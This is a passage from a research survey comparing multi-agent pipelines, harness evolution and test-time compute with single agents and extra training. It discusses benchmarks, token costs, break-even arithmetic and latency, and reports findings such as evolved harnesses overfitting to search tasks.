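| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
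| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, where debate led by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. Over 40% of debate's lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, and they warn that their count of Gemini's thinking tokens is approximate.

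At large budgets the single agent's lead almost disappears. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent gained 0.8 points, while the design with a judge gained 8.7. However, the budget was only a ceiling, and the single agent often stopped far below it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a ceiling of 1,000 tokens, it used fewer than 300 on average, about half as many as the sequential design. The single agent may have levelled off because it stopped early, and a vote over several runs could have used the remaining tokens.

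Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can read, and M is the set of messages that other agents write from C. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can leave out evidence in C but can't add any, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with C.

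Unlike an ideal reader, a real model often answers better after writing out its reasoning, even though that text adds no new evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes about a similar result of his own that a limit on information doesn't determine which method makes better use of the same number of tokens.

### Agents that serve customers

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested longer tasks by simulating customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. In one setup, a single agent handled the whole conversation and any changes to the company's records. In the other, a multi-agent team split this work among an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser.

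The comparison matched the two systems on tokens written, because in a pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of prompts. In each conversation, the team could write up to four times the 75th percentile of the tokens the single agent wrote per conversation.

The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of model and business, and about equally well in the other. In the 12 pairings of the main analysis, the team lost by a weighted average of 28 points. About a third of its conversations ran out of tokens, and these accounted for 74% of the lost accuracy. By the 45% threshold from the 260-configuration study, the team should have helped in two pairings, but it lost by 13 and 22 points in them.

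Yang and Shi then removed the limit in three pairings. In one, the team caught up with the single agent by using 5.5 times as many tokens. In another, it remained 10 points behind. In the third, the systems had already tied under the limit.

The team was seriously handicapped, though, because its orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Showing it the definitions raised this share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the definitions included. Their results are therefore good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams with a better-informed orchestrator. The policy adviser did not bring a clear safety benefit either. The team made wrongful changes in 43 of 1,950 conversations and the single agent in 55, a difference that chance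 could explain.

A smaller test found little difference in accuracy. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model working alone on simulated household tasks with a team that added a planner and a critic. Each system had the same number of model calls for improving its prompts. The team then completed 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task.

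### When agents hold different evidence

Communication helps more when no agent has all the evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one coin, or even two, reveals nothing about the answer, so a vote is no better than guessing. If the agents tell one another what they see, they can answer with certainty.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a harder case in which five agents choose among four candidates, judged on ten criteria. Every agent sees the same four criteria, which favour a wrong candidate. The other six together favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. An agent that reasons correctly from its own evidence will choose the wrong candidate, so a vote should fail.

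With Llama 3.1 8B, the debate was right 18.2% of the time, and a vote over 30 samples, which used almost as many tokens, was right 1.0% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, so the debate's lead over the vote does not show that communication helped. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A single call that received all ten criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604.

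A leading model might share its evidence more reliably than this small one. Even so, a designer who can put all the evidence in one context should probably try that first. The case for a team is stronger when the evidence is too long for one context, as in the web research that recursive language models handled, or when privacy rules keep records apart.

A team may also help when a single agent can read all the evidence but can't use it well. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better with 30% of the text replaced, but the sequential design was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the sequential design ahead.

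### Token costs across harnesses

Two agents that use the same model can differ greatly in cost because their harnesses give the model different amounts of text to read at each turn. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The token figures below include failed attempts.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
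|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. With only 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks. The paper's failure breakdown gives slightly different counts of solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

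The factor of 40 may be too high. Goose's figures with Qwen work out to about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally rereads its instructions and the growing transcript at every turn, so 750 seems too low to be a complete count. Vats and Golev say differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain some of the gap.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a smaller effect in a larger test, with three models and three harnesses. Across 642 software tasks, the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, although with one model, Inkling, one harness scored 5.8 to 7.5 points below the other two. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three.

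These differences complicate any test at a matched budget. If a single agent's harness uses twice as many tokens as it needs, a pipeline may beat it at equal cost without having a better structure. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against cost for different combinations of model and harness. They also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs, so a developer looking for the best simple alternative to a pipeline should test more than one reasoning setting.

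## Searching for the pipeline itself

A developer can leave the design of a pipeline to a program. The program changes the prompts, tools, memory or control flow, tests the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the changes that raise the score. Researchers call this harness evolution. The model's weights stay fixed. Critics who cite Sutton object to pipelines whose structure comes from a person's guess about how to do the task. If harness evolution works, the structure no longer has to come from such a guess.

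### From prompts to whole harnesses

Early optimisers changed one part of a harness. ProTeGi and OPRO, both from 2023, revise a prompt using the results of earlier versions. DSPy, also from 2023, tunes the prompts and worked examples in programs that make several model calls. Later systems also changed the harness's structure. AFlow, for example, searches among graphs that specify which model calls run and in what order.

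Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, estimate that several well-known optimisers learn from only 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback at each step. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of prompts, commands and outputs, and a failure may result from a choice the harness made many steps earlier. Their system, also called Meta-Harness, therefore stores everything and lets a coding agent decide what to read:

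1. Start: the system tests a few existing harnesses on a search set of tasks. It saves each one's code, scores and execution traces (full records of what the model read and did) in a folder.
2. Inspect: the coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folders for the causes of failures.
3. Propose: the agent writes one or more new harnesses as Python programs.
4. Test: the system discards programs that don't fit the required interface, runs the rest on the search set and saves the results.
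5. Finish: after a fixed number of rounds, the system returns every harness that no other harness beats on both accuracy and cost.

A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The log of one run on command-line tasks shows how the agent uses the traces. The agent's first two harnesses combined bug fixes with a new prompt, and both scored worse than the starting harness. The agent noticed that they shared the prompt and tested the fixes without it, and the score fell much less. After six failures in a row, it stopped changing the control flow and produced the best harness in the run by adding a single shell command that lists the available files, programming languages and tools before the model's first turn.

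On text classification, the typical harness reached 50.0% when the agent could read the traces and 34.6% when it could read only code and scores. Adding written summaries of the traces raised the second figure only to 34.9%.

### The reported gains

The table compares the harnesses that Meta-Harness found with the best hand-designed alternative in each test. Figures are percentages of tasks solved.

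| Test | Best hand-designed alternative | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets used in the search | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The mathematics harness finds similar solved problems and adds them to the prompt. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over using no examples, but a standard retrieval method achieves most of that gain. They could not reproduce the 81.8% result on TerminalBench-2 from the public code.

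The classification and mathematics scores come from tasks that the search never used. On TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as standard practice on a benchmark too small to split, and they checked the harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. But with Opus 4.6, the harness they found beat the better of their two starting harnesses by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks.

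Meta-Harness also outperformed a simpler search that writes each new harness without learning from earlier ones. With the same number of harness tests, the best result on the classification search set was 56.7% for Meta-Harness and 44.2% for the simpler search. This is good evidence that the loop is an effective way to search for a harness, but a developer could instead use the computation to make more attempts at the tasks.

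### Five attempts on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave each method a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, and from the second on, the model reads a summary of the previous one.
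- Harness evolution attempts every task once per round for five rounds, and revises one shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task between attempts.

The harness evolution results come from a system called Agentic Harness Engineering, so they do not test Meta-Harness directly. All methods started from a minimal harness with one command-line tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

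| Method | Without tests | With tests: pass@1 | With tests: pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the models had to judge their own work. Parallel sampling gained 4.1 points over a single attempt, while harness evolution lost 0.8 points. The whole loss came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The other two models gained slightly. The budget doesn't count editing the harness, so the comparison slightly favors evolution.

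With tests, the pass@1 figures for parallel sampling and the evolved harness differ by 12.3 points, but they measure different things. Parallel sampling's 82.0% is coverage, because it used the benchmark's own grading tests to pick a successful attempt out of five. The evolved harness made one fresh attempt at each task and scored 2.1 points higher than the initial harness, which also made one attempt.

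The pass@5 column is closer to a like-for-like comparison because it counts the tasks solved within five attempts for both methods. Harness evolution still trails parallel sampling by 3 points on this measure, so five successive versions of the harness together solved slightly fewer tasks than five attempts with the original.

A comparison on the search tasks also leaves out reuse, the main reason to evolve a harness. Evolving it took 5 × 89 = 445 attempts. If a developer then had 1,000 new tasks, one attempt at each would bring the total to 1,445, whereas parallel sampling with five attempts per task would need 5,000 and a way to choose among them. Even a small gain per attempt could justify the search if it carried over to the new tasks.

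Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on another 10 and scoring it on the remaining 34. The initial and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2%. With the evolved harness, Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each of the 34 tasks is worth almost 3 points, so the test could have missed a small gain. When they doubled the budget to ten for Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 63.0% on these tasks and the initial one 63.3%.

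One proposed explanation for the weak results is that the edits mostly recorded fixes for particular tasks. In the harness scaling runs, for example, one edit specified which version of a program to install, and another added facts about a specific dataset. A competent agent can usually rediscover such facts within one attempt, so the edits saved time on tasks it could already solve.

### Shortcuts and transfer

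In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide the gains from evolving a harness into overfitting, extra computation and better design. To measure overfitting, they disable every shortcut they can find in the evolved harness and see how far the score falls. To measure the effect of extra computation, they give the original harness as much computation as the evolved one uses and see how far the score rises. The remainder is the most that better design could have contributed. Across 21 significant gains, overfitting explained 54% on average and extra computation 14%.

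Some of the shortcuts were extreme. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line controller that looked up 47 kinds of object in a table of likely locations. The controller solved every task used in the search without calling the model. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search had the same correct option, a statement that a stronger result can be proven, and three evolution systems learned to pick it.

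New tasks from the same benchmark may not expose a shortcut like this. One evolved LiveMath harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the familiar option, but only 22 of the other 71. An evolved harness can still fail to improve on the original when no shortcut is detected. In two of the four Meta-Harness runs on SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found neither overfitting nor a benefit from extra computation, yet both evolved harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks.

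*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that evolved harnesses can transfer when the search is designed for it. The method starts with pairs of runs in which the same agent solved a task once and failed it once. From each pair, a model writes a rule for when to intervene and what the agent should check. The researchers keep a rule only if it activates selectively on other tasks and does not depend on the original task's solution. They learned the rules from 100 separate tasks and froze them before testing. With three models, each in two harnesses, scores rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points on two other coding benchmarks.

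They also explain why good agents are hard to improve. Suppose an agent solves a share p of tasks, and a new harness rescues a share r of its failures but breaks a share q of its successes. The net change is

(1 − p)r − pq

A new harness solves a fraction r of the tasks the agent used to fail and fails a fraction q of those it used to solve. If the agent originally solved half of the tasks, the new harness helps as long as q is smaller than r. If it solved 90%, q must be less than a ninth of r. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a harness evolved with Meta-Harness gained 12.7 points on tasks the agent had failed but lost 16.8 on tasks it had solved, which lowered the score from 73.2% to 69.0%. The TransHarness rules gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7. With rules from only 25 or 50 source tasks, the score was lower than with the original harness, so the method seems to need a fairly large and varied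 set of source tasks.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using two secure-coding benchmarks. Harnesses that Meta-Harness evolved on one benchmark scored below the baseline on the other. A system that separated general changes from benchmark-specific ones, and transferred only the general ones, beat the baseline by 14.2 and 23.3 points.

### Changing the harness during a task

Long games were a clear exception to Wang and colleagues' negative results. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, they let the agent change its harness for each game by writing notes, instructions and small programs while it played. In the baseline, sequential refinement, the agent kept revising its play in a fixed harness. Both could make up to 2,000 moves per game. The score rose from the baseline's 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about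 80% with each model.

Much of this came from programs the agent wrote for itself. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols but misjudged their size. When it could write only notes, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, it made one that read the pixels exactly and recognised rotated symbols, and it finished the game in 256 moves. In another game, Opus 4.8 wrote a search program that worked out the solution before it moved any pieces.

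The 80% overstates how much more the agents could solve, since the number of levels completed rose by less than 40% with either model. ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by squaring the ratio of a person's moves to the agent's, so halving the agent's moves can quadruple its score. Reasoning and running tools don't count as moves, so agents with the same move limit may use different numbers of tokens. The baseline also had its memory switched off. With Opus 4.8, restoring memory alone raised the score to 59.3.

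Both methods had 12 hours for each of five EdgeBench games, including time spent editing the harness. Changing the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, about 11% overall. Scores were slightly lower in three of the ten model-game pairings.

Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit harness changes because they leave a lot of room for improvement, require adapting to unfamiliar rules and return detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the model can solve at all. This explanation is plausible, and the kind of task probably matters, because harness scaling did slightly worse than sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench when both had feedback from tests, but better in the games, which also return feedback. However, the models and starting harnesses also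 changed, and the game experiments did not include parallel sampling, which was the best method on Terminal-Bench without tests.

The advantage may extend beyond games. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed time budget to make real software run faster, and compared the results on 50 test projects after four hours. An agent with a fixed harness made the software 1.44 times as fast. A harness evolved in advance on other projects gave only 1.28. Revising the harness between attempts at the same project gave 1.54, and letting the agent decide when to pause and revise it gave 1.70.

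### Learned structure and Sutton's objection

Lee and colleagues cite Sutton's essay for a pattern in which general methods overtake hand-engineered ones once they can search the same space. Haldar calls the system "very bitter-lesson-pilled" in a blog post titled *Meta-Harness*. The loop itself deserves that description because it can test more harnesses without redesign, works in any domain that has a score, and leaves the diagnosis to a coding agent that should improve as models do.

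But the harness it produces can still contain the built-in knowledge that Sutton warns about. A table of where to find tomatoes is as useless in a new environment if a program wrote it as if a person did. Ding and colleagues suspect that the coding agent already knew ALFWorld from its training. If so, the loop copied that knowledge into code and discovered little. A harness can also depend on the model that runs it. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) found that each of two models did better with its own evolved harness than with the other's.

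Learning the structure therefore addresses Sutton's objection about where the structure comes from, but only partly addresses his concern that built-in knowledge stops improving. A larger search budget did not improve results on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, while the TransHarness rules improved with more source tasks. The agents that wrote tools during a game come closest to what Sutton asks for, because they discovered what each game required while playing it. But they started every game from the same harness, so they could not reuse tools from earlier games.

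## Dividing compute between training and use

The pipelines described so far take a trained model and use more compute on each task. A developer could instead use that compute to train a better model, which might need less repeated sampling or none. The choice depends on how much test-time compute it takes to replace a given amount of training, and on how many tasks the model will do.

### Jones's experiment with Hex

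*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this exchange rate in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits the purpose because simply enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and played them against one another. The best were on par with a program that plays these boards perfectly.

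In Hex, when play was better than random but not yet perfect, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. By that comparison, training works a little like best-of-n, though he says the match may be a coincidence.

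Jones trained all the networks with a tree search of 64 positions per move, then varied the search at test time from one position to 512 on the 9 × 9 board. With ten times as much training compute, a player could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. A player that needed 450 units of computation per move would need 30 after ten times the training, and 2 after a hundred times. Once the search is down to a single position, more training compute can't reduce it further.

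These are ratios, and the absolute amounts of compute differ enormously. Suppose training takes 10¹⁶ operations and each move takes 3 × 10⁷, roughly the scale of Jones's larger experiments. Ten times the training adds 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves about 2.8 × 10⁷ per move, so it reduces total compute only if the player makes more than 3 billion moves. Jones attributes the difference to the fact that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

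### How far the exchange goes

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the Hex analysis and found that the rate depends on how strong the player already is. They also estimated rates for contest programming, using data from DeepMind's AlphaCode. The table converts their results into factors.

| Method | Reduction in training compute | Increase in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex, weak play | 10 times | 40 times |
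| Tree search in Hex, strong play | 40 times | 13 times |
| Sampling programs, ten submissions allowed | 10 times | 28 times |
| Sampling programs, unlimited submissions | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Search is a more efficient use of compute in strong play because larger networks alone fell short of perfect play, and only more search closed the gap. At perfect play, training and search can no longer be traded for each other, and a single combination of the two requires the least compute.

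The last row is the most favourable to pipelines and the least certain. It applies only where checking takes little effort and failed attempts do no harm. Villalobos and Atkinson also extrapolated their curve over twice the range of the data, and in similar data on mathematics problems, the gains from more samples eventually stopped. For most tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to replace about a factor of ten in training compute, and combinations to replace a factor of 100 to 1,000.

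A more recent estimate is similar. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores of many models and concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much compute at test time. The token counts he gives imply a smaller factor, about 14. To reach 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The models also differ in age and developer, so training compute may not explain all of the gap. At every level of training compute, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens.

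### Snell and colleagues' comparison with a larger model

In the classic test for language models, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on competition mathematics. They trained the small model to revise its answers and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 samples, and chose the best way to use the available compute at each level. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. The larger model gave one answer per question.

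To match the total computation, they counted training as well as use. A model with M times the weights, trained on the same text, takes M times as much computation to train and M times as much per token to run. If the developer trains the small model instead, its test-time compute can increase by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it read in training. The 3 is the ratio of training to running computation per token, 6N to 2N. With M = 14, the small model can use 258 times its usual test-time compute if R is 0.16, 63 times if R is 0.79, and only 16 times if R is 22.

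At lower values of R, the smaller model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. The larger model usually won on hard questions or when R was high. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little.

This pattern is expected from the arithmetic of repeated sampling. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 258 samples include at least one correct answer 93% of the time, compared with 15% for 16 samples. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, even 258 samples include one only 0.3% of the time, and a perfect verifier would not help because there would almost never be a correct answer to select.

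The comparison favoured the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues used the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty, and they left out the compute used for the 2,048 samples. They could also have given the larger model a few samples of its own. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns about such problems in scaling research generally, noting that a deployed system has no answer key and that its operator also has to pay for building the verifier.

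### Small models trained for many samples

Later comparisons had conflicting results. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when the small model used a well-chosen search strategy. But in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), teams built from an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored below the 64.3% that the 70-billion-weight version achieved with one chain of reasoning, even when the teams used more computation. The researchers had compressed both models, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

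*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such mixed results. In its simplified model, drawing more samples works better than training more if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

A pipeline can also improve results by showing the model material from its training data again. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes a system that looks up passages from the training data, ranks them and takes a vote over several answers. Without these aids, a model would have needed at least 11 times as much pretraining to match the system's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

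The kind of training matters too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of charts showing scores on AIME competition problems. A hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from test-time compute. The Epoch article rightly treats this estimate with caution, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis.

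Snell and colleagues took both models as given. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* examines how to train a model that will answer each question many times. It jointly optimizes the number of weights N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k. Training uses 6ND operations and sampling uses 2Nk per token of output, each limited by a separate budget. Within these budgets, a smaller model can be trained on more text and produce more samples.

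Chinchilla scaling, a standard rule from 2022, is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. With the training budget in one of the paper's experiments, this gives a model with 455 million weights trained on about 9 billion tokens, and the sampling budget is enough for about two samples. For the same training cost, a model with 37 million weights could be trained on about 115 billion tokens, and the sampling budget is enough for 27 samples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model's coverage was 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best model that followed the rule. Small models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

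This result weakens the idea that a developer must choose between training and pipelines, since longer training can improve each sample and reduce the compute it needs. But the experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights and measured coverage. With a weak verifier, extra samples would help less, and the best model would probably be larger. The budgets for training and use were also fixed separately, so the paper doesn't show how to divide a single budget between them.

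### The break-even number of queries

Dividing the money requires a count of how often people will use the system. Suppose a larger model costs ΔT more to train and c′ per query to run. A pipeline built on the existing model makes n calls per query at a cost of c each. If both give equally good answers, the pipeline is cheaper over Q queries as long as

Q(nc − c′) < ΔT

The left side is the pipeline's extra running cost, and the right side is the training cost it avoids. Snell and colleagues' matching formula expresses the same balance in arithmetic operations.

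Suppose the larger model costs $10 million more to train and $0.10 per query to run, and the pipeline makes 50 calls per query at $0.01 each. The pipeline then costs $0.40 more per query, so the two break even at 25 million queries.

| Queries | Pipeline | Larger model, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $10,001,000 |
| 1 million | $500,000 | $10.1 million |
| 25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
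| 1 billion | $500 million | $110 million |

A service with a million queries a day would reach the break-even point of 25 million queries in 25 days, while a laboratory with 10,000 difficult questions never would. If early stopping cut the pipeline to 20 calls, the break-even point would rise to 100 million queries, which could change which option is cheaper. Building a verifier for $2 million would lower the break-even point from 25 million to 20 million queries, because that cost offsets part of the saving on training.

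If nc is less than c′, the pipeline uses less compute at any number of queries. This can happen because larger models use more compute per token and do not always need fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from one family, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on tasks such as adding long lists of numbers. Larger models could handle longer lists, but their correct answers were not consistently shorter. In such a family, a model with ten times the weights uses roughly ten times as much compute per query, so a pipeline that makes fewer than ten calls to the smaller model uses less compute to run. By contrast, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute needed fewer tokens for a given score. Because these findings differ, developers should measure c′ for their own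 task.

Emadi points out that a team may reasonably treat training as already paid for in one decision and count its cost in another. A company that rents models doesn't pay the training cost ΔT directly, because the provider recovers it through the price. The company only has to compare nc with c′.

Pipelines suit rare, valuable tasks because the cost of training is spread over few queries, and each query is valuable enough to justify a high running cost. The Nemotron olympiad system used about 610 million extra tokens on one problem after the contest. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is about $1,220, which is little to pay for a useful mathematical proof but far too much for an answer to a question about a phone bill.

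Heavy use of a model favours spending extra computation on training rather than on each query. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people each sending one query a day, with 1,000 tokens per query. Over a year, running a model the size of GPT-3 would take about ten times as much computation as training it. Drawing two samples per query instead of one would therefore add the equivalent of about ten training runs. Hardware is also a limit. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that fewer copies of a model can run at once when each task needs more computation.

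An operator can also change the balance over time. Snell and colleagues suggest training the model on the results of its own test-time search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. A company could start with a pipeline while demand is low, then train on the pipeline's accepted answers once demand grows. Some methods blur the distinction between training and use by adjusting the weights separately for each task. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, this kind of training took about 76% of the measured computation, partly because the researchers repeated it under many settings. This computation counts toward c because the operator must repeat it for each new task.

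### Waiting time

Two pipelines that cost the same can take very different amounts of time. Suppose a call costs $0.01 and takes 30 seconds. Twenty independent samples cost $0.20 and, if they all run at once, finish when the slowest one does, after about 30 seconds. A revision loop of twenty calls costs at least $0.20 and takes ten minutes, because each call has to wait for the one before. Checks add both cost and time.

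Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote on MATH-500, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The long chain reached the same accuracy with about a ninth as many tokens but took 1.6 times as long. A developer who pays by the token would choose the long chain, and one who has to answer quickly would choose the vote.

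The vote was faster because a processor generating a single answer spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights to produce the next token of several answers at once. Going from one sample to 16 raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points with almost no extra delay. By 64 samples, the further gain was slight, and the delay had begun to increase because the processor also has to store and read the growing text of every answer. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier research on the best use of test-time compute for largely ignoring memory access.

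These measurements used hardware with spare capacity. A provider already processing many customers' requests together has less of it, so extra samples would slow those requests sooner. Sequential work can also be sped up. Wang and colleagues made generation up to 1.64 times as fast by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for a larger one to check. At that speed, the ten-minute loop would take about six minutes, which is still too long for a customer on the phone but fast enough for a proof search that runs overnight.

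## When later models overtake a pipeline

A pipeline that gives the best answers when a developer builds it can be a poor choice a year later if a newer model does in one run what the pipeline did in many calls. This happens partly because models improve in general, and partly because training teaches them to carry out a pipeline's steps themselves, such as trying alternatives and checking them.

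### How training absorbs structure

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training makes these habits more common without anyone having to write a rule for them.

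Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include a check. Attempts with a check are right 60% of the time, and the others are right 30% of the time. Among the correct attempts, 18% include a check, so a model that learns to imitate only its correct attempts will check 18% of the time in the next round. The odds of checking double with every round. After five rounds, the model checks 78% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from 33% to 53%.

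This resembles the expert iteration that trained AlphaGo Zero, except that the search takes place in the text the model writes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution may break one of a puzzle's constraints and that it will look for alternatives. A pipeline might have used a separate model call to check the solution.

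A model that has absorbed a pipeline's structure still needs test-time compute. On one puzzle that both solved, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects the growth in reinforcement learning to become impractical soon, because it started from a very low base. Most further gains from this kind of training would then need many more reasoning tokens per task. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting that the amount of reasoning peaks and then falls as a model learns a task.

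In the invented example, checking could become more common only because the model already did it sometimes. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that most training of this kind makes rare successes common without adding new abilities. A trained model solved more problems than its base version with one sample per problem, but the base version solved more with enough samples. Some critics replied that many of the base model's successes were correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Others reported that models trained for longer solved problems on which the base model always failed.

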